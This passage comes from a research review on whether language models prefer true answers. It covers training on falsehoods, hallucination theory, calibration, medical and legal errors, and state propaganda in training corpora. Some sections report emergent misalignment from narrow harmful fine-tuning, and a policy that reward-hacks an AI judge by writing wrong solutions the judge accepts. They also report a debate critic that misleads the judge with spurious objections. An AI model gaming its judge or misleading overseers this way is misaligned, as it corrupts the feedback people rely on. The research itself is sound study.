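Training reduced the official framing by about 14 percentage points in all four versions. The models trained on false answers scored the same as those trained on true ones on both framing and deflection. The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 3 27B, and in versions that used reinforcement learning or training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Because the truth of the answers made no detectable difference, these results are evidence against both a bias toward truth and a spread of dishonesty.

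One objection is that the models had not known the right answers and so had simply learned wrong ones. To address this, the researchers sampled 16 answers per post and kept the 34 wrong answers that a judge rated as persuasive. A probe on the activations just before the model began to reason recovered the true gender in 74% of these cases. Training on these answers increased the official framing on the censorship questions, which no other version had done. But it did not change how often the model lied under pressure, and the researchers did not run all their other tests on this version.

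Thirty-four examples is a small sample, and the probe's success does not show that the model used the information. The researchers acknowledge studying only one kind of hidden knowledge. They suggest that broader dishonesty may require a stable role, repeated success at concealment, or private information that a model can use over a long period. Ordinary post-training may also have already produced so many gaps between what the model knows and what it answers that a few more make little difference.

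### Bad examples that do spread

When Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on common misconceptions, it gave more false answers to questions on unrelated subjects. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. The size and even the direction of this effect can vary with the checkpoint. The negation neglect study also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each with a warning not to respond like that. The model became misaligned at about the same rate as a copy trained without the warnings, although not every model tested did.

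Personas plausibly explain the difference. Someone who repeats one superstition probably believes others, and someone who hides flaws in code may well wish people harm in other ways. But a wrong guess about a blogger's gender indicates almost nothing about the person who makes it. If this explanation is right, training on a falsehood changes a model's other answers when pre-training has linked that falsehood to a recognisable kind of author, and how far it is from the truth matters less.

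Some evidence supports this. Giving a model a benign reason for the bad examples can reduce emergent misalignment, as one would expect if the examples normally suggest a malicious author. But in the gender experiment, instructing the model to play a deceiver who knows the truth and argues for the opposite had no consistent effect, even though it should have supplied a suitable persona. Nobody appears to have varied the link between a falsehood and its typical author while keeping the rest of the training the same.

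### Learning from wrong reasoning

Training on wrong answers can make a model better at finding right ones. *Shape of Thought* fine-tuned small models on worked solutions to maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of a set of school maths questions correctly after training on correct solutions written by people. After training on a larger model's solutions, it answered 58% correctly if those solutions ended in the right answer and 59% if they ended in the wrong one.

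Most of those solutions contained plenty of correct work, so this does not mean that the small model recovered the truth from falsehoods. The researchers inspected ten of the larger model's wrong-answer solutions and found that six had only minor problems. Of ten with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed. The larger model's writing style also contributed. When it paraphrased the human solutions without changing their content, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy on a harder set of competition problems rose from 17% to 20%.

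To see how much bad reasoning that model could tolerate, they had the larger model write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with its right-answer solutions:

| Solutions used for training | Best accuracy on competition maths |
|---|---|
| written by people, correct | 17% |
| written by a model, right final answer | 23% |
| written by a model, wrong final answer | 19% |
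| 25% thoroughly flawed | 18% |
| 50% thoroughly flawed | 14% |
| 75% thoroughly flawed | 12% |
| 100% thoroughly flawed | 8% |

Training on fully flawed solutions left the model worse than before fine-tuning, when it had scored 12% without examples in its prompt and 17% with four. On a puzzle that requires an exact sequence of operations to reach a target number, training on solutions with right answers worked about twice as well as training on solutions with wrong ones. The small models seem to learn from whatever correct steps a solution contains, but they do not filter out the errors when it contains little else.

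### Whether reflection restores the truth

An implanted falsehood usually conflicts with something else a model has learned, so careful reasoning might expose it. Slocum and colleagues tried to prompt such reasoning in several ways. They told the trained models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and used Claude 4 Sonnet to argue against that fact over four turns by pointing out contradictions.

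Most of the falsehoods persisted through all of this, and the models often defended them with supporting details from the invented world. Egregious falsehoods were less stable. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The falsehoods were much less robust when they appeared only in the prompt, and the models often abandoned them under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the methods by training a model on documents that follow from false facts stated in its prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still gave way to repeated objections more easily than one with the false fact trained into its weights.

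Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before answering, on six false facts and used four methods to make it reason for longer. None consistently reduced its belief in the falsehoods. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F and a comparison of the two temperatures, but its answer was still the false one, 450°F. The model rarely changed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning, whether true or false. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model then began to repeat itself, so a model that can reason productively for much longer might do better.

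Tests of the models' activations gave similar results. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false, except for the most egregious errors. Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes to find any direction in the activations that separated the false claims from the true ones, including facts left out of the probes' training. These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

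Training on most falsehoods therefore leaves a trace that probes can detect, but the trace isn't necessarily disbelief. One of these probes relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. Comparing the falsehoods with true facts implanted in the same way controls for some of these differences, but perhaps not all.

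### Rewarding a model for convincing a judge

Reinforcement learning can also train a model on false answers without anyone writing them. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model assigns the reward, so the model gets the same reward for a mistake the judge accepts as for a correct answer. One proposed remedy is debate, in which a critic argues against each answer before the judge decides.

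Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compared these methods at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style maths problems with a weaker model as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the share of votes in favour was the reward. In debate, the same Gemini model also played the critic, whose reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

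Without a critic, the model's accuracy rose from slightly below the judge's own score of about 67% to a peak of 72.6%. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for many more steps. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%, so debate with a critic closed about 45% of the gap between that score and the peak without a critic. The stability matters more than the two extra points, since a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked. However, debate training used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions, so slower training might explain part of its stability.

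Debate also needed a limit on the length of critiques. Without one, the critic wrote more and more and won on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words prevented this, but left out arguments that might have helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment on easier maths in which answers became more accurate even though the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

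Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same pressures without changing a model's weights. It sampled many solutions to each problem and selected those the judge preferred. On ten programming problems, stronger selection raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. On abstract visual puzzles, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Also selecting the most effective critiques made almost no difference, so an ordinary prompted critic may provide most of the benefit. The main experiments covered only 28 problems. An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that debate training made a judge's verdicts 4 percentage points more accurate, whereas training a model to persuade without an opponent did not improve them.

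In these experiments, rewarding a model for persuading a judge makes it more accurate as long as true answers are the easiest way to persuade. When the model finds an easier way, pre-training does not reliably keep it accurate.

### Which falsehoods meet resistance

As predicted, falsehoods are harder for a model to learn when they contradict basic knowledge, as a false law of gravity does. Models learn plausible technical errors and invented events with little difficulty. Even for egregious errors, the experiments do not show whether the difficulty arises because the claims are false or because they are surprising. Reflection also helps with claims that contradict basic knowledge, because a model can only detect conflicts with what it has already learned. It did little against plausible falsehoods, even with direct instructions to doubt them.

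Falsehoods do not always spread less than truths. Training on detailed and varied documents can make a model use a plausible falsehood in distant tasks, and training on misconceptions or malicious examples can change its behaviour on other subjects. Wrong guesses about bloggers hardly spread, but the same was true of right guesses. In all these cases, how far a falsehood spreads depends mostly on how much it contradicts what the model has already learned. A surprising truth that contradicts a widely shared misconception would be held back just as much.

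## Subjects with settled answers: mathematics, science, medicine and everyday facts

A base model can get a settled question wrong because it favours a falsehood or because it never learned the answer. If the training text doesn't contain a person's date of birth, for example, a bias toward truth can't supply it. Researchers can use an answer key to count a model's errors in each subject, but the count alone doesn't separate these two causes.

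### Facts the text states once or never

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that predicts its training text well must invent some plausible facts, called hallucinations, even if everything in that text is true. The proof covers arbitrary facts that a model can't work out from other text, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular café last Tuesday.

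How much a model invents depends on how many facts appear exactly once in its training corpus. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of arbitrary facts, 200 of which report a fact found nowhere else in it. If we pick a statement at random and treat it as the last one added, there is a 20% chance that its fact was new to the corpus. The next statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of reporting a fact that the corpus lacks. A model that predicts well has to reserve about that much probability for unseen facts, but it can't distinguish them from the far more numerous falsehoods of the same form, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods.

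In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds for at least 99% of training sets:

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents, n. Miscalibration here is the gap between the probabilities the model assigns to pieces of information and how often such information occurs in natural text. The last two terms are small when falsehoods far outnumber facts and the corpus is large.

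Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions, and to training text that sometimes answers "I don't know". For questions whose answers follow no pattern, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;sr-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the text, divided by the number of training examples, N. E_c is the set of plausible wrong answers to question c, and δ is a simple measure of miscalibration.

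Suppose a corpus gives 100 million birthdays, and 20 million of them belong to people whose birthday it gives only once, so the singleton rate is 0.2. To get the bound, we subtract 0.005 because each question has 364 wrong answers, and 0.015 for the term that depends on N. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore get at least 18% of birthdays wrong when the questions come up as often as they do in the text. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so the bound is nearly tight. With only 10,000 birthdays, however, the term that depends on N would be 0.90 and the bound would be useless.

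A model could memorise all 20 million birthdays that appear once and still make errors about people whose birthdays it has never read. The singleton rate only estimates how often such people come up.

Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that appear many times in training text or that follow from a rule, such as 572 < 120,523. The same should hold for references to articles, because CVs, indexes and other papers repeat them. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), contrasts country capitals with birthdays. All the capitals appear repeatedly in training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

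### What the theorem assumes

Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation* that, under the theorem, any statement the source of the training text could produce counts as a fact. If Wikipedia is that source, a misconception it repeats counts too. The theorem therefore can't show whether a model prefers the truth to a common falsehood. It sets a limit on how well a model can do on questions its training text leaves open.

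Kalai and Vempala also assume that documents are independent samples with no errors and at most one fact each, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Real text gives more clues about which unseen statements are true. A graduation date, for instance, narrows down the year of someone's birth, though not the day. The theorem allows for some variation in how likely the unseen facts are, but the bound weakens as this variation grows. Errors in the training text would presumably raise the model's error rate further.

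Das and Srivastava found a gap in a version of the theorem that drops an assumption about how probable unseen facts are. That version's bound weakens as the corpus grows, until it guarantees nothing, which seems to leave open the possibility that enough data could remove hallucinations. They prove new bounds that do not weaken with corpus size and instead depend on the model's innovation rate, the probability it gives to statements not in its training text. Under the theorem's assumptions, poor calibration alone does not protect a model from hallucinating if it still produces new statements.

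Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between hallucinations and facts seen only once in training. They used models that predict each word from the one before it, trained on film facts from IMDb. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, hallucinations rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate stayed below the share of facts seen once because miscalibration also increased, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from that share. They also fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies. In one of these, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training made the model overconfident about them and reduced hallucinations by about 40%. Repeating examples late made the two GPT-2 models worse, but repeating them at the start helped. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper, so it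 is not a fully independent check. Nobody has run the same test on full pre-training.

A LessWrong commentary, *paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, covers only the abstract and introduction of the 2025 paper and expresses doubt that random facts explain most hallucinations. It also raises the question of how the paper's argument accounts for limited model capacity and for graders who reward plausible mistakes. The paper does treat weak models as a separate cause of error, but it discusses mistaken graders less, though they could make a model give a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one.

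The commentary also repeated one of the paper's examples, asking models for Adam Kalai's birthday. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 said they didn't know, while DeepSeek's default chat model guessed. This fits the theory, because Kalai and colleagues claim only that base models must hallucinate, and a post-trained model can learn to decline.

### Whether confidence matches accuracy

Calibration helps distinguish ignorance from a bias toward false answers, because a well-calibrated model has little confidence in its answers when it knows little about a subject.

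Early evidence came from multiple-choice questions, where the probabilities a model gives the letters A to D show its confidence. Kadavath and co-authors (2022) found that large models were mostly well calibrated on such questions when they were suitably formatted. In OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023), the pre-trained model's confidence matched its accuracy well on a multiple-choice exam, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

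Open questions are harder to score, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question at temperature 1 and had another model group them by meaning. They used the largest group's share of the answers as the measure of confidence. They tested models of half a billion to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, including trivia and school maths. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

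Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the pre-training loss. If a model gives its top answers 70% probability but they are right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce its loss. Training should find such an easy improvement, provided that the model can estimate in advance how likely it is to give each answer. The researchers prove part of this argument and conjecture the rest. The argument correctly predicts that base models become poorly calibrated when they reason step by step, since they can't estimate which answer they will reach before they start.

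A well-calibrated model does not necessarily prefer the truth. Suppose a model matched the frequencies in its training data on questions like the earlier example, where 40 of 100 documents state the truth. If the other 60 documents were scattered across many wrong answers, the model's top answer would always be right, but it would be only 40% confident in it. If they all gave the same wrong answer, it would be 60% confident and always wrong. Base models are well calibrated on real trivia, which suggests that their uncertainty there comes mostly from missing knowledge rather than from conflicting documents, though underconfidence on some questions could also cancel out overconfidence on others.

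Post-training usually makes calibration worse. In the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any style of answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reviews similar findings and notes that calibration can get worse even as accuracy improves. Answers also depend more on a question's wording after post-training. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the base version of Llama 2 was well calibrated on individual phrasings of a question, while the chat version's answers varied more between phrasings.

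Chat models probably make confident mistakes partly because of how developers score them. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses never scores worse than one that abstains. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got over three quarters of the questions wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. A chat model's confident mistakes are therefore weak evidence about what it learned in pre-training.

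Wrong answers are easier to catch when they vary than when they agree. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when asked for Kalai's birthday three times, and comparing them would have shown that it was guessing. Kalai and colleagues tested this kind of check on SimpleQA by having four leading models answer twice and abstain when the answers conflicted. Errors fell, but so did the number of correct answers. A shared misconception could pass this check, because a model may well repeat it both times.

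Most of this evidence comes from trivia, maths and mixed exams. It does not show whether base models are equally well calibrated in medicine and law.

### Arithmetic and code

The training text rarely contains any particular long sum, but it contains enough worked examples for a model to learn the rule. A model mostly makes errors here because it has not learned the rule or cannot apply it. Kalai and colleagues relate such errors to the task of sorting valid statements from errors, where half the statements are valid ones from the text and half are random errors. The model "accepts" a statement if it assigns the statement a probability above a threshold. Whatever causes the errors, the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate at sorting, with small corrections for calibration and for the number of valid statements. A model that sorts 10% of the statements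 wrongly will therefore produce errors at least about 20% of the time.

The simplest example is a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. Those two words don't determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun that decides it came earlier. If both cases are equally common, the model gets at least half of them wrong, however much text it is trained on.

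Letter counting shows the same problem in a modern system. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". It receives the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, so it has no direct access to the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found the single D. Both models are post-trained, so the comparison shows what reasoning adds, not what pre-training alone achieves.

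Careless mistakes in arithmetic tend to produce many different wrong answers, which favours the true one. In controlled corpora, large enough networks also gave correct derivations slightly more probability than their frequency in the data warranted. But when people take the same shortcut, they make the same mistake, as in the bat-and-ball puzzle. The larger OLMo 3 model's sudden failures on simple sums also happened because it took a shortcut, continuing the sequence in the prompt, and not because it lacked knowledge.

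Code should resemble arithmetic because programmers can check it by running it. Forums contain many broken programs, but they often contain the corrections too. There is less direct evidence about base models for code than for arithmetic, because the best-known tests, such as SWE-bench, mostly measure post-trained systems that can use tools.

### Well-documented facts

Base models are more accurate on facts that appear more often in their training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* found that OLMo's recall of facts was closely related to their frequency early in pre-training, and that the relationship strengthened later. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found a correlation of 0.74 between OLMo-7B's accuracy on a type of fact and how often the two names in such facts occur together.

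Counting facts in a corpus is less exact than these figures suggest. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact whenever a sentence contains both of its names, such as "Canberra" and "Australia". It would therefore count a sentence denying that Canberra is Australia's capital as an occurrence of that fact. Common facts also tend to have more supporting text around them, so the correlation does not prove that repetition alone raises accuracy.

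A model may also fail on a question about a well-known person because the question uses an unusual name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often text mentions a person or thing under any name with how often it uses a particular name. Both frequencies predicted Pythia-12B's accuracy, although total mentions predicted it better.

Language models can get some facts right even when those facts are rare in their pre-training data. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the star and constellation names appeared together in its data only about 21 times on average. Many star names contain a form of the constellation's name, as Alpha Centauri does, so the model may be working out the answer from the name. How often a fact appears in the data should matter most when the question contains no such clue.

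### Specialised medicine and law

Medical text repeats the basics of common diseases but may cover a rare one in only a few papers. A model might therefore get a rare drug's dose wrong. It might also suggest an outdated treatment that doctors once widely recommended. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested several models on about 16,500 medical questions, and none did very well. The tested models included Llama 3.3, which is post-trained, so the scores don't isolate what pre-training contributed. Low scores on specialised questions also don't show that a model is biased toward false answers, because it may lack the relevant information.

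Legal cases also vary in how often they appear in text. Textbooks and later judgments discuss leading cases many times, while an ordinary ruling may appear once. A court has fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting research that contained cases invented by ChatGPT. By Kalai and Vempala's argument, inventing references is not statistically necessary where real ones appear repeatedly, so limited capacity or post-training may be the cause. Legal rules also differ between countries, and a model could answer a question about a small country with a large country's rule. That would be a coherent error, but there is little evidence on how often base models make it.

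Nobody appears to have measured the singleton rate for medical or legal facts in a real pre-training corpus, so we can't tell how much of the error in these subjects is unavoidable.

### Knowledge that has changed

When doctors revise a recommendation, the old version stays in the training text. If a corpus contains ten documents with the old advice for every one with the new, a model that matched these frequencies would give the new advice a probability of about 9%. Reliable authors gave the old advice when it was current, so a model that recognised reliable authors could still repeat it unless it also took the documents' dates into account.

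Models do better in tests than this simple count suggests. *Facts Fade Fast* scored models on 512 questions whose answers had changed, once against the old answers and once against the new. Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points higher on the new answers, and OLMo scored 2.9 points higher. Both leads are small, and both models still gave many outdated answers.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found a much stronger lean toward current advice. The study changed the year in questions about current guidelines so that the correct answer came from an older guideline. Models were 25% to 54% as accurate on the older guidelines as on the current ones. This may be because more text discusses the current guidelines, or because the models ignored the year in the question. The paper suggests that either pre-training or post-training could have weakened the older knowledge.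 This lean is useful to a patient today, but it is not a general preference for truth, because questions about what a guideline recommended in a past year also have settled answers.

Models can also give answers that only partly reflect new medical advice. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) distinguishes between answers that keep the old advice, hybrids that mix old and new advice, and answers that leave out a critical condition. For example, a hybrid might recommend a new drug on an old drug's schedule. A model could give such an answer even if no reliable author had ever written it, so the answer's frequency in the training text can't directly explain the error. If the advice changed after the training text ends, the model can't have learned about the change from that text.

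Retracted research should be even harder to get right, because a journal may publish one short notice while hundreds of papers keep citing the article. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. GPT OSS 120B wrongly labelled 82% of them as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and a DeepSeek R1 model 88%. When the models correctly identified a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it.

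A model that treated every article as valid would also miss retractions, and it would nearly always be right about other articles. In Thelwall's check of 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, there were only 28 false claims of retraction based on titles and abstracts. Claims of retraction were thus over a hundred times more likely for the retracted articles, so the models had picked up some information about these famous cases, though they still missed most of them. All three models had gone through post-training, and Thelwall tested whether they identified retractions, not whether they treated the findings as true. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confidently repeating an invalidated claim, but one example does not show how common this is.

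### The same question in different languages

Asking a model the same question in several languages keeps the fact constant but changes the text the model can draw on. If it answers correctly in English but not in Finnish, it does not lack the fact altogether. A general preference for truth should help it give the same answer in both.

Models often answer the same factual question differently in different languages. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) asked the same trivia questions in six languages and found that Granite-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were about seven percentage points less accurate in some languages than in English. Larger models were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still varied between languages. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (Ai, Ihsani and Kan, 2025) found that consistency depends partly on language family and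 script, in both pre-trained and fine-tuned models.

*Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) traced many inconsistencies between a model's answers in different languages to a late processing step, where the model turns a concept shared between languages into words of the target language. Bypassing the final layers made answers more accurate and more consistent, so the model had represented some of the facts it failed to state.

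Agreement between a model's answers in different languages can also mislead. *ECLeKTic* (2025) points out that a model may have memorised a famous fact separately in each language, which would look like shared knowledge. A better test uses facts that are well known in one language and obscure in the others.

Post-training can reduce the differences between languages but does not reliably remove them. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages, using OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on familiar kinds of question but not the most consistent answers. The gains from the method that most improved consistency did not carry over to freely written answers. The gains from a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between languages carried over best to free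 recall and to new languages, at least on the multilingual base model.

These studies measure accuracy and consistency, but not whether the wrong answers in each language match misconceptions common among its speakers. Until someone checks this, poorer results outside English are better evidence of missing or inaccessible knowledge than of a bias toward false answers.

### The subjects compared

Few studies have counted the false answers in a real corpus, so the entries on how often text states the truth and whether errors agree with each other are partly estimates based on the kind of text involved.

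| Subject | How often text states the truth | Whether errors agree | Measured result | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | rarely for a given sum, but a rule covers them all | slips scatter, shortcuts agree | calibrated on school maths when answering directly | base |
| Code | often, alongside broken programs | mixed | little direct evidence on pre-training alone | mostly post-trained |
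| Well-documented facts | many times | familiar mix-ups agree | accuracy rises with frequency; calibrated on trivia | base |
| Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays | often only once, or never | scatter | unavoidable errors at about the singleton rate | theory and small trained models |
| Specialised medicine | often for common diseases, rarely for others | probably mixed | no very high scores on 16,500 questions | includes post-trained |
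| Law | often for leading cases, rarely for minor ones | probably mixed | invented cases, but no good error rate | post-trained |
| Revised medical guidelines | old and new versions both appear | agree on another version | accuracy on old guidelines 25–54% of that on current ones | effect of pre-training not isolated |
| Retracted research | retraction notices are rarer than citations | agree that the article is valid | 82–88% of retractions missed | post-trained |
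| Facts asked in other languages | usually less often than in English | not measured | about 7 points less accurate in two 8B models | base and post-trained |

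## Subjects with disputed or unknown answers: politics, ethics, forecasting and research judgement

Some questions have no answer that everyone accepts. Scientists have established that humans are warming the climate, but many people still dispute it. Nobody can yet know who will win next year's elections. And philosophers disagree about whether any fact makes eating meat right or wrong.

The way researchers can measure truthfulness depends on the kind of question. On a contested fact, they can still score a model against the evidence, then check whether its mistakes favour one political side. On an open question, they can record the model's forecast and compare it with the answer once that is known. On a moral question, they may only be able to examine the reasoning, for example by checking whether the model contradicts itself or resists arguments against its first opinion.

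### Truthfulness training and political lean

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning a model to prefer true statements, even about uncontroversial subjects, usually gave it political preferences. They fine-tuned Pythia base models of three sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters, as reward models that score true statements above false ones. They used four training sets: TruthfulQA, science questions, claims based on Wikipedia, and 4,000 basic truths and falsehoods written by language models. Each reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5, with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic in each pair.

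In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training set, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with model size. It also varied by topic. The table combines the overall lean with the adjustment for each topic, from a regression across all 12 combinations:

| Topic | Score of right-leaning statements minus left-leaning ones |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
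| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Healthcare | +0.02 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

The differences between topics don't fit well with one explanation for the lean, that left-leaning statements are more often true. The lean was smaller on climate change, which has the most settled facts of these topics, than on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. The political statements aren't labelled as true or false, so the data can't show whether this explanation is right.

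Fulay and colleagues tested two other explanations. The first was that the training sets contained political claims. They found such claims in only about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other sets, and the lean appeared even after they removed them. The second was that false statements and right-leaning ones share a style, such as more frequent use of "not". They trained a simple model that uses only short word sequences. On the set of facts written by language models, its lean resembled that of the larger models, so style may explain the lean there. On the other three sets, there was no clear relationship between its lean and theirs.

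Pre-training is therefore a likely source of the lean, although the experiment doesn't show how it produced it. Under the persona hypothesis, this could happen if authors who get scientific facts right also tend to write left-leaning text about unions, because a reward model that learns to favour those authors would favour their politics too. GPT-3.5 might also have made the left-leaning statements more convincing. Fulay and colleagues warn that its biases could have affected the pairs.

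A finished chatbot's political lean is poor evidence of its base model's. Reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left, and Fulay and colleagues cite a study by Santurkar and others in which base models moved left after fine-tuning.

### Propaganda in the training text

Governments can deliberately change how often a political claim appears in training text, both by publishing it and by suppressing its critics. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, for long stretches of wording shared with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found such wording in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions,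 the share was between 3% and 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a count of web addresses would miss most of them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports such a count for FineWeb, another family of public corpora, where state media sites supplied just 0.2% of the Chinese pages. Copying also removes the name of the source, which a model could otherwise use to discount a claim.

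State media make up much more of the text in some smaller languages. Li and colleagues put the share at 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen and 7.8% of Belarusian. Their count includes editorially independent public broadcasters, which supply all of the 6.4% in Scottish Gaelic, so a high share does not always mean propaganda.

State media supplied only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but the proportion of state-media pages from outlets under government editorial control had risen from 39% in 2013 to 93%. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to publishers blocking web crawlers, because the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. They applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every year, but the 2022 classifications give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

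*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language text, partly because Russian law suppresses dissent from the state's position on LGBT rights. Russian-language web text on the subject is therefore one-sided, whatever Russians privately think, and a model trained on it could present the state's position as a consensus.

Waight and colleagues tested whether state media change a model's answers by giving Llama 2 13B additional pre-training on Chinese documents, followed by standard post-training in English. After 6,400 scripted news articles, almost 80% of its Chinese answers to questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's. After 64,000 scripted articles, its answer described China as a democracy, whereas the original model's answer had described it as an autocratic country.

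Unscripted state news and ordinary Chinese web text moved the answers in the same direction, but less, so some of the shift comes from training on Chinese text in general. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' article for Good Authority, adds that a model is influenced more by recently added documents, so the same articles might have a smaller effect when mixed into a full pre-training run.

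The effect was strongest when the researchers asked questions in Chinese, which suggested a way to test commercial models whose training text is secret. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that annotators read both in one language. The annotators judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that were not about China. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figure was 73% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for the more capable GPT-4o.

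Waight and colleagues then compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern in a later test of 38 countries.

A favourable answer may be true, and the comparison between countries shows only a correlation. Post-training can also change these answers. For example, fine-tuning on blog posts made Qwen less likely to adopt the Chinese state's framing. Still, if a model were strongly biased toward truthful answers, its assessment of a government should not depend so much on the language of the question.

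### Forecasting events after the training text ends

A model can't have memorised the outcome of an event that happened after its training text ends. Researchers can therefore ask for a probability, wait for the event, and compute the Brier score over N questions:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here p_i is the forecast probability of "yes", and o_i is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast adds 0.01 to the sum if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) used this score on events after each model's cutoff, and averaged five predictions per question to reduce noise.

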